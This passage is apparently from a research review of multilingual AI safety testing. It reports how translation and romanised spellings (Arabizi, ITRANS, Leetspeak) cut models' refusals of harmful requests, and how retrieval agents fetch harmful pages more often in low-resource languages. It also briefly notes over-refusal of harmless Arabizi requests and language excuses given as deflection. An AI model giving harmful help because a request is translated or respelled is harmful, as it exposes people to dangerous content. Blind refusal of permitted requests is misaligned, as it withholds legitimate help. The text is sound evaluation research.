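The first condition is conceptual coherence: the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that fails it. One attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first could succeed with any of 392 answers per prompt, while the second had only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%.

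Translation can break this condition in less obvious ways. One English prompt in the joint exercise asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", a more innocent request. The Cantonese annotators judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had already expired, so reproducing one was no longer a violation. Similarly, if Farsi annotators count a polite change of subject as a refusal and English annotators do not, the two refusal rates measure different behaviour, however accurate the judge is.

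The second condition is measurement validity, which means each rate must accurately estimate the quantity it stands for. The prompts can make a rate inaccurate. In one widely cited study, Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found only one where helping would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

The judge's errors can also distort the comparison between languages. The paper derives the same equation as above, with harmful answers in place of refusals, and gives an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each system, but it labels 46% of the first system's answers harmful and 60% of the second's. Those figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, against 90% and 30% for the second. Equal accuracy in English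 and in L is therefore not enough. The rates of both types of error have to match, or the tester has to correct for them.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and say that researchers rarely do so. Multilingual tests should also report it separately for each language.

### Later tests and advice to developers

The network followed some of its own advice in its next exercise, which tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). According to its *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), the testers gave two agents tasks in nine languages that involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They used two judges instead of one and translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task, but annotators could still see the judges' verdicts.

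People also scored how comprehensible the agents' output was, separately from whether the agents passed the safety test. This score is useful, but it measures how clearly an agent writes rather than whether it understood the task. In one type of task, the request is harmless but easy to handle unsafely. An agent fails such a task if it misunderstands and does something potentially harmful, or if it cannot use its tools. A low pass rate on these tasks may therefore reflect incompetence, carelessness or both. The denominator of the pass rate also includes tasks that nobody could assess, so a technical breakdown lowers the rate as much as a harmful action does.

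The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has given developers similar advice. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends reporting results by language, along with how much the human raters disagreed, and validating automated judges separately in each language and cultural context. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure outside English may come from the model, the filters around it, or both.

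The forum wants evaluations of these risks to measure how much a model adds to what a user could do without it, not just whether the model follows its policy. The result therefore depends partly on the model's competence in each language, and a model that draws on technical sources in L might add more than an English test would reveal. But the forum does not recommend checking whether a model understood the requests it refused or failed to answer.

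## Web-retrieval agents: asking the model what the request says

A tester can check whether a model understood a request by asking it, in a separate session, what the request says. Nawal and colleagues did this with ten models and seven languages in a study of web-retrieval agents, models that can fetch web pages before they answer. This let them compare harm rates between requests a model understood and requests it didn't.

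### One exchange, three languages

In the main experiments, the user makes a harmful request and supplies the address of a web page. The model can call a tool to fetch the page. If it does, it receives a stored copy and writes an answer. The 296 requests and pages come from HarmURLBench, which has 1,405 pages for 320 harmful behaviours. The same team built this benchmark for *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026). Nawal and colleagues used only pages that directly help with the harmful behaviour, so any model that fetched one had material for a harmful answer.

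The languages were English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, though only the first experiment below used all seven. Each experiment changed one part of the exchange:

| Experiment | Request | Page | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request language | Varies | English | Model chooses |
| Page language | English | Varies | Model chooses |
| Answer language | English | Translated | English or the page's language, as instructed |

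The third experiment helps separate the two parts of competence. The request stays in English, so misreading an Igbo request can't explain why a model gives worse answers in Igbo. The model may still have trouble writing Igbo or reading the page.

Four of the models are small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Two are mid-sized open models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The other four are Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. These are closed, meaning their developers don't publish the weights. The closed models date from 2025, so their rates may not hold for current ones.

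### Why the tool call has its own score

An agent can decline to fetch the page for a harmful request, or it can fetch the page and then refuse to help. Nawal and colleagues therefore reported both the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call and the share of answers after a call that were harmful. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of 30 models in five languages, also scores tool actions separately from verbal refusals.

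Claude Haiku 4.5's results show why one score isn't enough. In English, the model called the tool for 21% of the harmful requests, and 44% of the answers that followed were harmful. In Haitian Creole, it called the tool for 74%, and 37% of the answers that followed were harmful. Multiplying the two rates shows that it fetched the page and then gave a harmful answer for 27% of all requests in Haitian Creole, compared with 9% in English, even though the second rate alone makes it look slightly safer in Haitian Creole.

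Across the ten models, tool calls on harmful requests rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages. The groups differed more in what happened afterwards:

| Models | Tool calls: English / Chinese and Hindi / other four | Harmful answers after a call: English / Chinese and Hindi / other four |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 62% / 76% / 92% | 64% / 58% / 53% |
| Mid-sized | 33% / 41% / 40% | 56% / 64% / 63% |
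| Closed | 39% / 44% / 71% | 47% / 67% / 61% |

The harm rates in a row cover different requests, because the models let more through in some languages than in others. That doesn't explain the closed models' higher harm rates outside English. On requests that reached the answer stage in both languages, their harm rate was still 19 to 39 points higher than in English, depending on the language.

A tool call is weaker evidence of willingness than a harmful answer, because a model that can't read Lao can still recognise a web address and fetch the page. As a benign control, Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful request with a request to summarise the same page. The closed models called the tool for about 95% of these benign requests in both English and Igbo, while their call rate on harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo.

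This control could detect a general habit of calling tools more often in Igbo, even though a rate of 95% can't rise much. The rate on harmful requests rose by 1.45 logits. An equal rise would have taken the benign rate to almost 99%, but it fell by a fraction of a point.

In Igbo, the small models called the tool for 92% of harmful requests and 94% of benign ones. One would expect similar rates from models that couldn't read the requests, but the control can't show whether that is the reason.

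Faulty translation explains at most part of the increase. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the 202 Igbo requests that three automated judges had accepted as faithful, the ten-model increase was 23.3 points instead of 27.5. They also translated the Igbo requests back into English and showed them to the closed models, which called the tool for 50.0% of them. That rate is about 11 points above the one for the original English requests, out of a total gap of 34 points. So roughly a third of the gap might come from wording that changed in translation, or less if the second translation introduced errors.

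The pattern also holds when the user doesn't supply an address. When the closed models had to choose a page themselves, their call rate rose from 14.9% in English to between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other languages.

### The stated-goal probe

The comprehension probe gives the model only the translated request, without a tool or web address. The instructions are to summarise the request in one English sentence and label it harmful or safe, without fulfilling or refusing it. GPT-4o then compares the summary with the original English request and passes the summary if the task, target and topic are the same.

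Since the summary is in English, a model can pass without being able to write Igbo. And since the model doesn't have to help with anything, it has little reason to refuse. The probe therefore comes fairly close to measuring comprehension alone. These are the shares of goals that the models recovered:

| Request language | Small | Mid-sized | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
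| Chinese | 93.6% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Hindi | 82.3% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | 83.4% | 91.8% |
| Swahili | 44.0% | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| Lao | 27.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Igbo | 10.0% | 60.1% | 73.5% |

Bad translations aren't the main reason for the low scores. On the Igbo requests that passed the strictest translation checks, the small models still recovered only 14% of the goals.

The probe may be too lenient, because a summary can pass even if it makes the request sound harmless. The harmful-or-safe labels suggest this wasn't a large problem. Of the requests they understood in the four lower-resource languages, the small models labelled 58% to 72% as harmful, compared with 67% in English.

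The probe also limits how much of the rise in tool calls misunderstanding could explain. In Igbo, the closed models called the tool for 73.3% of requests and failed to understand about 26.5%. Even if they called it for all the requests they misunderstood, they must also have called it for at least (73.3 − 26.5) / 73.5 = 64% of those they understood, well above the English rate of 39%. For the small models in Igbo, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 22%, against 62% in English, so their willingness could be lower than in English, the same or higher. In Haitian Creole, which the small models understood better, the minimum is 87%.

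Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most extreme case. It called the tool for every harmful request in Lao and Haitian Creole, though it recovered 99% of the goals in Lao and 97% in Haitian Creole.

These calculations assume that a model understands the same requests in the probe as it does when acting as an agent. That may not be true, since the probe warns the model that a request might be harmful, while the agent sees a web address that may hint at the topic.

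A probe like this can also reveal blind refusals, in which a model refuses a request it hasn't understood. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that handle images and other media from the user's point of view, and asked them separately about the harm in each request. The models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the others. A request counted as understood only if the model recognised the harmful intent, so some of the 24.4% may come from models that knew what was being asked but missed the danger.

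### Harm on understood and misunderstood requests

Nawal and colleagues then matched each probe result with the same model's answer to the same request. The next table covers the four lower-resource languages and leaves out requests for copyrighted text. Each cell gives the harm rate in English and then in translation, for the same models and requests:

| Models | Understood in translation | Not understood in translation |
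|---|---|---|
| Small | 67.9% → 71.0% | 63.8% → 53.7% |
| Mid-sized | 48.2% → 52.7% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| Closed | 47.8% → 67.1% | 42.7% → 70.7% |

The small models became less harmful only on requests they misunderstood. On requests they understood, their harm rate stayed about the same, so there is no sign that they were less willing to help. The closed models gave harmful answers far more often to requests they understood, and weaker safeguards explain this better than poor comprehension does.

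More surprisingly, the closed models' harm rate rose even on requests they had misunderstood, and the small models still gave harmful answers to more than half of those they had misunderstood. The web page is probably the reason. It was in English in this experiment and contained help with the harmful behaviour, so a model could produce a harmful answer by summarising it without knowing what the user had asked. The earlier formula for the harm rate rules this out, so it doesn't fit a retrieval agent.

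The result for the small models depends on excluding the copyright requests, which are 80 of the 296. With them included, harm fell from 79.8% to 69.4% on understood requests and from 71.9% to 55.8% on misunderstood ones. The second drop is only about 6 points larger than the first, compared with 13 points larger when the copyright requests are excluded. One reason to exclude them is that harm in those cases means reproducing protected text, and a model may reproduce less of an English page when it answers in another language.

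The relation between comprehension and harm also changes direction between groups of models. Across combinations of model and language, better comprehension went with more harm in the six open models (a correlation of 0.42) and with less harm in the four closed ones (−0.39, which could be chance). Anyanwu and colleagues found a similar reversal between languages, with a correlation of 0.25 in Yoruba, which most of their models understood poorly, and −0.76 in Nigerian Pidgin, which they understood better. Those two correlations are based on only six models. But the pattern makes sense if a model must understand a request before it can help with it or recognise that it should refuse.

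### Sorting the non-harmful answers

To find out what the non-harmful answers were, Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into refusals, failures and answers that were at least partly harmful after all. A failure is a generic, misdirected or garbled answer, much like the deflections in other benchmarks. Combined with the harm rates, the audit gives estimated shares of *all* the answers that followed a tool call. These compare English requests with the average for the four lower-resource languages:

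| Models | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.3% → 52.7% | 25.7% → 24.1% | 8.2% → 22.0% |
| Mid-sized | 56.0% → 62.8% | 32.4% → 24.6% | 5.0% → 9.5% |
| Closed | 46.5% → 60.7% | 47.9% → 32.4% | 3.2% → 5.1% |

The small models' harm rate fell by about 12 points because they failed more often, not because they refused more often. In the closed models, refusals fell by about as much as harmful answers rose.

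A model that doesn't call the tool isn't always refusing. In Haitian Creole, only 54% of the small models' replies without a tool call were refusals, and most of the others were failures. All of the closed models' non-empty replies without a call in that language were refusals.

The answer-language experiment has a further category, language deflection, for answers that decline because of the language of the page or the answer. The next table covers only non-harmful answers, after an English request and an instruction to answer in the page's language:

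| Models | Answer language | Refusal | Language deflection | Failure | Partly or fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Chinese | 50.5% | 8.4% | 28.4% | 12.6% |
| | Igbo | 8.9% | 19.3% | 69.6% | 2.2% |
| Mid-sized | Chinese | 79.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| | Igbo | 70.4% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Closed | Chinese | 76.6% | 5.8% | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| | Igbo | 81.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |

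In Igbo, only about one in eleven of the small models' non-harmful answers was a refusal, even though the request was in English. The average for the mid-sized models hides a large difference between two models. Refusals made up more than 90% of Qwen 3.5 27B's non-harmful answers in each of the four languages tested, compared with 17% to 46% of Gemma 4 31B's. The Gemma figures are based on about 20 answers per language.

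Some language deflections may be excuses rather than admissions of inability. In the closed models, switching the required answer from English to the page's language raised the harm rate from 50.3% to 57.4% on 1,448 matched pairs of answers. About a third of the net increase of 103 harmful answers came from cases where the model cited language difficulties when told to answer in English, but gave a harmful answer based on the same page when told to answer in the page's language. This suggests that it could read the page well enough both times.

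That rise was mostly in Chinese and Hindi, where the closed models refused less when they had to write in the language. They refused more when they had to write in Igbo or Swahili, even though translating the request into either language had made their answers much more harmful. Their safeguards therefore seem to weaken when the request is in Igbo or Swahili, not when the answer is.

No human checked the audit's labels, and the boundary between refusal and failure is uncertain. A vague answer with no usable detail counts as a failure, but a model might be vague on purpose. Deflections and failures make up 79% of the small models' non-harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili combined, or 63% without the vague ones. The harm labels are also less certain in these languages, because native speakers checked them only in English, Chinese and Hindi.

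### The trap in keeping only understood requests

Using a comprehension probe to discard the requests a model misunderstood, then comparing refusal rates on the rest, can create an apparent difference in willingness where there is none.

Suppose that a test has 50 plainly worded harmful requests and 50 technical ones. In every language, a model refuses 90% of the plain requests it understands and 50% of the technical ones. It understands everything in English, but in language L it understands all the plain requests and only 10 of the technical ones:

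| Requests compared | Plain / technical | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood in English | 50 / 50 | 45 + 25 | 70% |
| Understood in L | 50 / 10 | 45 + 5 | 83% |
| The same 60 requests in English | 50 / 10 | 45 + 5 | 83% |

The filter alone produces the difference between the first two rows, because it removes most of the technical requests in L and none in English. A tester comparing those rows would wrongly conclude that the model is less willing to help in L.

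Statisticians call comprehension a *post-treatment variable* here, because the treatment, language, affects it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Post-Treatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that filtering on such a variable can bias a result in any direction and by any amount. They found that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals had filtered on or adjusted for one. Some had dropped participants who failed a check that they had taken in the material, which is much like dropping requests the model misunderstood.

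The last two rows of the table compare the same requests and correctly show no difference. This is principal stratification, which sorts cases by what would happen under both conditions. Here the groups are requests the model understands in both languages, only in English, only in L, or in neither. As *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) explains, the treatment can't change which group a case belongs to, so comparisons within a group are sound.

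In experiments on people, researchers usually can't identify who belongs to these groups. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, reanalysed an experiment by White, Nathan and Faller, who e-mailed US election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the e-mails from Latino names and 70.5% of the others. White and colleagues also compared how friendly the replies were, but that comparison leaves out officials who didn't reply, and the name affected who replied. Each official received only one version, so researchers can't know who would have answered both. Without further assumptions, the effect of a Latino name on friendliness among those officials could be anywhere from −66 to +65 percentage points.

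A tester can give the same language model both versions of each request and see which requests it understands in both. Errors in the probe can still put a request in the wrong group.

Coppock also describes keeping everyone in the comparison by counting an e-mail that was never sent as "not friendly". The equivalent in a safety test would be to count every misunderstood request as not refused. This avoids the selection problem, but it measures the share of requests that the model both understood and refused, which again mixes competence with willingness.

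Comparing only requests understood in both languages has a drawback too, because the result applies only to those requests. Suppose the model in the example refuses just 10% of technical requests in L, instead of 50%. On the 60 shared requests, its refusal rate is 83% in English and 77% in L. If its next version understands all 100 requests in L and its willingness is unchanged, it will refuse 70% in English and 50% in L. The 7-point gap on the shared requests is accurate for those requests, but it greatly underestimates the 20-point gap across all 100.

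The group can also be very small. In the retrieval study, the smallest Qwen model understood 3.7% of the Igbo requests, about 11 of the 296. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes the same objection to similar comparisons in medicine, where the group may even be empty and researchers may not know who belongs to it.

Nawal and colleagues avoid the simple form of the trap in their table of understood and misunderstood requests, because they compared each translated request with its English original, and the models understood nearly all the originals. But we can learn little about Igbo from their result for the small models, because Igbo accounts for only about 8% of the goals those models recovered in the four lower-resource languages. The comparison also covers only requests where, in both languages, the model called the tool and gave an answer with a usable harm label.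 Llama 3.1 8B called the tool for 294 Igbo requests, but only 79 of the answers had such a label.

Zhou and colleagues tried the same restriction in their experiment on translating parts of a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 points more often when the words that ask for something were in Spanish than when the words naming the harmful act were. The difference was also 5.3 points in Chinese. They then asked Gemini, separately, to state both parts of each prompt, and kept only the behaviours for which it got both versions right:

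| Language | All behaviours | Understood in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.3 points (188 behaviours) | 4.6 points (130) |
| Chinese | 5.3 points (187 behaviours) | 6.0 points (133) |

The estimate fell in Spanish and rose in Chinese, but both changes are well within the margin of error. Before the restriction, the Spanish estimate was the difference between 12 behaviours that Gemini refused only when the asking words were translated and two that it refused only in the other version. After the restriction, the counts were seven and one. There is no sign that misunderstanding caused the difference, though the original effects were too weak to pass the study's correction for multiple tests.

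Zhou and colleagues use the restricted figures to check the main result, not to replace it, because translation affects comprehension. The restriction might matter more in a language that Gemini reads less well than Spanish or Chinese.

Their main result also covers only a selected set of requests. They began with 300 harmful behaviours and dropped 55 because automated annotators couldn't agree on where the parts of the prompt began and ended. They dropped another 55 because at least one of the nine language versions failed an automatic check, usually of whether the prompt had kept its meaning. Requiring all nine versions to pass keeps the comparison between languages fair, but none of the 45 copyright behaviours and only three of the 20 on chemical and biological harm remained.

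## Romanised Arabic and Hindi: testing reading without an answer to refuse

A model asked to summarise a harmful request still has to write about it, and might decline. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) instead uses a test in which the model only chooses among four possible meanings. The results suggest that a model that can work out what a request means when asked may not do so unprompted before answering.

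### Three respellings

Bin Safi took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, an English benchmark, and prepared versions in Arabic, Hindi and English. Each version has two spellings, so the written form changes while the language stays the same.

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, with no standard spelling. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found 69 spellings of one common phrase in a collection of Algerian comments. A single spelling can also be ambiguous, as with "matar", which can mean "airport" or "rain". A model can learn Arabizi only from examples, so a poor result might just mean that its training data had too few. ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin characters, avoids this problem because a simple program can convert it back to Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Leetspeak is English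 with digits in place of some letters, so a model's failure on it isn't due to a lack of English.

Many people write in romanised script. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) found in *Script Gap* that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages sent to an Indian maternal health service were in Latin letters. Bin Safi's Arabizi may be less natural, though, because it is a machine translation romanised by hand, whereas people are thought to use Arabizi mainly for dialects.

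The ten models are open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. All ten refused far less in Arabizi than in Arabic. Qwen3 4B's refusal rate fell the most, from 94% to 5%.

### Why a refusal doesn't prove reading

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response was a refusal, on topic, off topic or unusable. Bin Safi calls refusals and on-topic answers together "engagement". Many studies use a similar measure to show that a model read the request, but it is circular. It counts every refusal as proof of reading, which assumes that the blind refusal rate *g* is zero, so it can't be used to find how often models refuse requests they have read.

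That assumption looks doubtful for Arabizi. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) found that two of five models refused 45.0% and 49.6% of harmless Arabizi requests. Some of those requests touched on sensitive subjects, so overcaution may explain part of this. The assumption also looks doubtful for Gemma 3 1B, Bin Safi's smallest model, which refused 59% of the harmful ITRANS requests and gave no on-topic answers, even though it could barely convert ITRANS into Devanagari.

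### Choosing among four meanings

The main test shows the model a respelled request and four possible meanings, labelled A to D, in the ordinary script. One is correct, and the other three are the requests with the closest wording to it, so the model can't identify the answer from the topic alone. Bin Safi compares the probabilities that the model gives to each letter as the start of its response and takes the most probable letter as its choice. The model generates no text, so it can't refuse.

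Three controls make the scores easier to trust:

- **Rotated options.** Small models often favour a particular letter. Gemma 3 1B chose B in only 2 of 180 questions. Each question therefore appears four times, with the correct option in each position once.
- **A format check.** The model has to find a word-for-word copy of an ordinary-script request among the four options. If it gets 90% or less, its score on the respelled requests says little about reading.
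- **Options in English.** A model might match an Arabizi word to an Arabic one by sound, without knowing what either means. English options make that much harder.

Bin Safi reports this test for six of the ten models, which gives 18 combinations of model and spelling. Six failed the format check, including all three for Gemma 2 9B. Of the 12 that passed, nine come from three Qwen models. The next table covers Arabizi and ITRANS, with engagement measured on the same 50 requests:

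| Model | Arabizi: Arabic options | Arabizi: English options | Arabizi: engaged | ITRANS: Hindi options | ITRANS: English options | ITRANS: engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.5% | 56.5% | 4% | 96.5% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.5% | 63.0% | 10% | 95.0% | 75.5% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5% | 63.0% | 16% | 97.5% | 70.5% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Failed check | 56.0% | 32% | 80.5% | 61.5% | 44% |
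| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 50.5% | 20% | 55.5% | 47.0% | 32% |

On Leetspeak, the three Qwen models chose correctly about 80% of the time and engaged with 16% to 22% of the requests. In all 12 valid combinations, recovery (the share of correct choices) exceeded engagement by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. With English options, the difference was 15.0 to 53.5 points.

These differences are somewhat too large, because a model that reads nothing still scores 25% by guessing. If a model recognises a share *r* of the meanings and guesses at random on the rest, its score is *r* + (1 − *r*)/4, so

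r = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For Qwen3 4B on Arabizi with English options, this turns 56.5% into 42%, still about ten times its engagement. For Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 42% on Arabizi with Arabic options into 23%, barely above its engagement of 20%, and 47% on ITRANS with English options into 29%, below its engagement of 32%. The Qwen models clearly recognise far more than they engage with, but Llama 3.1 8B shows little sign of this gap.

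The failed combinations may also have had smaller gaps. When the wrong options were less similar, Gemma 2 9B passed the format check and scored 93.5% on Leetspeak, only 7.5 points above its engagement. With only 50 requests, a score of 78.5% also has a margin of error of about 11 points, and repeating each question four times does little to reduce it.

### Converting the text back

In Bin Safi's other test, the model must convert a respelled request into its ordinary script. For ITRANS, the exact correct output is known, so a program can compare the characters without a judge. In five of six models, more than 97% of the 200 conversions had a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is lenient, but the average similarity was also fairly high, between 0.77 and 0.93. The sixth, Gemma 3 1B, reached the threshold on only 22.5% of the requests.

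The model could refuse in this test because it has to write text, but the success rates are too high for more than a few refusals. A bigger weakness is that a model can convert letters without understanding the text, just as a person can learn to read Hindi aloud without knowing what it means. Gemma 2 2B reached the threshold on every request but engaged with only 6% of them. Bin Safi therefore reports conversion separately from the choice of meaning.

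### What the models wrote instead

The ten models answered 200 requests in each of the six forms, 12,000 responses in all. Each cell gives the share for the ordinary spelling and then for the respelled version:

| Response | Arabic → Arabizi | Devanagari → ITRANS | English → Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2% → 25.4% | 92.5% → 31.8% | 98.0% → 47.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% → 5.0% | 5.8% → 8.7% | 2.0% → 0.4% |
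| Off topic | 1.2% → 64.2% | 1.4% → 57.5% | 0.1% → 51.8% |
| Unusable | 0.1% → 5.5% | 0.2% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Nearly all of the lost refusals became off-topic text. A different judge, Claude Opus 4.8, checked the 548 on-topic answers and found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of them, or 1.0% of all responses. The rates for each model imply that 50 of these answered respelled requests and 66 answered ordinary ones, so respelling didn't increase harm overall, even though it cut refusals by more than half. The responses were short, at most 96 tokens (word fragments), but a check with up to 256 tokens found specific harm in only 1.5% of answers to respelled requests.

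The pattern is quite different in ordinary Arabic. Zbib and colleagues had people label a sample of responses, few of which were to Arabizi prompts. Among the responses to harmful prompts, 44 weren't effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful and only six were confused or irrelevant.

At least one model did seem more willing to help, though the averages don't show it. Llama 3.1 8B refused 90% of the harmful requests in Devanagari but only 9% in ITRANS, where it gave on-topic answers to another 25.5%. Of the ITRANS requests it either refused or answered on topic, it refused only about a quarter. Most of its on-topic answers contained no specific harm, but misreading alone doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

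Judges are less reliable on respelled text. Two judges agreed on whether a response was engaged in 95% of sampled cases in Arabic, but only 77% in Arabizi and 75% in ITRANS. Zbib and colleagues' judge was also least accurate on Arabizi, at 77.5%. Errors of this size make the exact shares uncertain, but they are too small to explain a rise in off-topic responses from 1% to 64%.

### Recoverable meaning and used meaning

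Bin Safi also checked whether models refused the particular requests whose meaning they had recovered. A meaning counted as recovered if the model chose correctly in at least three of the four positions. Models refused 18.0% of the 440 recovered requests and 8.1% of the other 160. After allowing for differences between combinations, the odds of a refusal were 2.44 times as high for recovered requests, but models still did not refuse 82% of them.

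Recovered requests may be simpler than the rest, which is the selection problem Zhou and colleagues warn about, but that can't explain a refusal rate as low as 18%. The same models refused about 94% of the requests in ordinary script. Even if every request they didn't refuse was among the recovered ones, they would still have refused about 91% of that group.

Reading competence therefore has to be split into *recoverable* meaning, which a model can work out when tested on it, and *used* meaning, which it works out while responding normally. In the formula for the refusal rate, R = c·w + (1 − c)·g, *c* should measure used meaning. Qwen3 4B refused 5% of the Arabizi requests, and only 0.5% of its responses were on topic, although its recovery score was 78.5%. Taking engagement (5.5%) as *c* gives a willingness to refuse, *w*, of 91%, close to the model's refusal rate in Arabic. Taking the recovery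 score as *c* instead gives a *w* of at most 6%, which would mean the model was willing to help with nearly everything it understood, and the low on-topic rate contradicts that.

The second estimate is more plausible, but it rests on 11 responses and uses the circular measure again. Bin Safi's tests avoid that circularity when measuring the meaning a model can recover from a request, but no equally clean test exists for the meaning it uses when it answers. The stated-goal probe that Nawal and colleagues gave their web-retrieval agents also measures only recoverable meaning. A low score on such a probe is good evidence that a model couldn't read the requests, but a model with a high score may still not have read them when it answered.

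### Restating the request first

If models can recover a meaning but don't use it, making them spell it out should bring refusals back. Bin Safi tried this with five models and 50 requests per spelling. The model first rewrote the request in its ordinary script, and then received its own rewriting as a new request. Refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. Averaged over the five models, the rates were:

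| Spelling | Refused as written | Refused after restating | Refused in the correct ordinary script |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| Leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% |
| Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% |

The method worked well for ITRANS, where all five models improved. Gemma 3 4B went from 34% to 86%. In Arabizi, three models gained 6 to 10 points (three to five requests each), and the other two refused slightly less than before.

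Bin Safi attributes the difference to the quality of the rewriting. Arabizi is ambiguous, and a model that rewrites the key harmful word as an innocent one then answers an innocent request. Across the 15 combinations, better rewriting correlated with a larger recovery of refusals (0.62). The correlation is still 0.58 without the one extreme case, in which Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on Leetspeak requests fell from 74% to 42%.

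This explanation makes the high Arabizi recovery scores harder to interpret. Qwen3 4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time, but it refused none of the 50 requests after rewriting them itself. Picking a meaning from a list is evidently much easier than producing it, because a model that recognises only one or two words may be able to rule out the other options. So there is strong evidence that models can recover the meaning of ITRANS text but don't use it, while for Arabizi, part of the problem seems to be that they can't read it well enough.

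Something similar happens with harmless text. Khullar and colleagues had models sort health messages by urgency, and the models did worse on romanised ones. When GPT-4o first converted the romanised messages to their native script, its score (a weighted F1, which combines precision and recall) rose from 75.9% to 80.1%, slightly above its 78.5% on messages that people had written in that script. The researchers also had a judge read another model's reasoning on the romanised messages that model got wrong. The judge found that the model had understood 73% of those messages in Hindi, but only 26% in Telugu and 19% in Kannada.

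### Do the models simply not understand?

Bin Safi presents the results as evidence against the argument by Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, that models can look safe in a language because they don't understand it. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". They tested three models that accept both images and text in 12 languages. Two of them, PALO and PARROT, had learned most of their languages late in training, from translated instructions. Both gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of harmful text requests in languages such as English and Spanish, but PALO did so for only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. Refusals were also rare in Bengali and Urdu, and many of the answers were irrelevant or repetitive.

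The third model, Qwen3-VL, was trained on multilingual data throughout and showed the opposite pattern. Its unsafe rate was lowest in English (3%) and highest in Bengali (16%). Malik and colleagues conclude that it understands Bengali well enough for gaps in its safety training to show.

They infer comprehension from the answers and never test it separately, so an irrelevant answer in Urdu could come from a model that can't read Urdu or from one that could read it if asked. In one experiment, they put the harmful words inside an image, in the local script, and added a harmless question asking the model to follow what the image said. When they asked that question in English and left the image unchanged, unsafe answers increased in several languages, which suggests the models could read more of the image than their earlier answers indicated.

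A study of maths problems has the same ambiguity. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 4B a correct English translation of the question at the start of its reasoning. Its accuracy on easy Swahili problems rose from 29.3% to 88.0%, so most of its errors came from misreading the question. But the translation came from the dataset, so this doesn't show whether the model could have translated the question itself. Other results in the paper suggest that it often couldn't. Across ten languages and five models, how well a model translated into English when asked correlated with its maths performance at 0.95.

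Both accounts are probably right, but for different languages. Bin Safi's models had already learned Hindi and only had to convert the letters. A small model reading Igbo can't rely on this, and small models mostly failed to explain what Igbo requests meant when Nawal and colleagues asked them directly. Respelled text is therefore a favourable case for finding meaning that a model can recover but doesn't use. But Aziz and colleagues found signs in models' internal activations that harm remains recognisable in low-resource languages while refusal collapses, which suggests that the pattern isn't confined to respelling.

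Bin Safi chose nearly all of the analyses after the fact, so they need repeating on new requests and larger models. The largest model tested, Gemma 3 27B, behaved differently from most of the others. It engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests, refused 74%, and gave specific harmful content in 4.0%, the highest Arabizi rate of the ten models. Models that read respelled text more fluently may go off topic less often and give harmful help more often.

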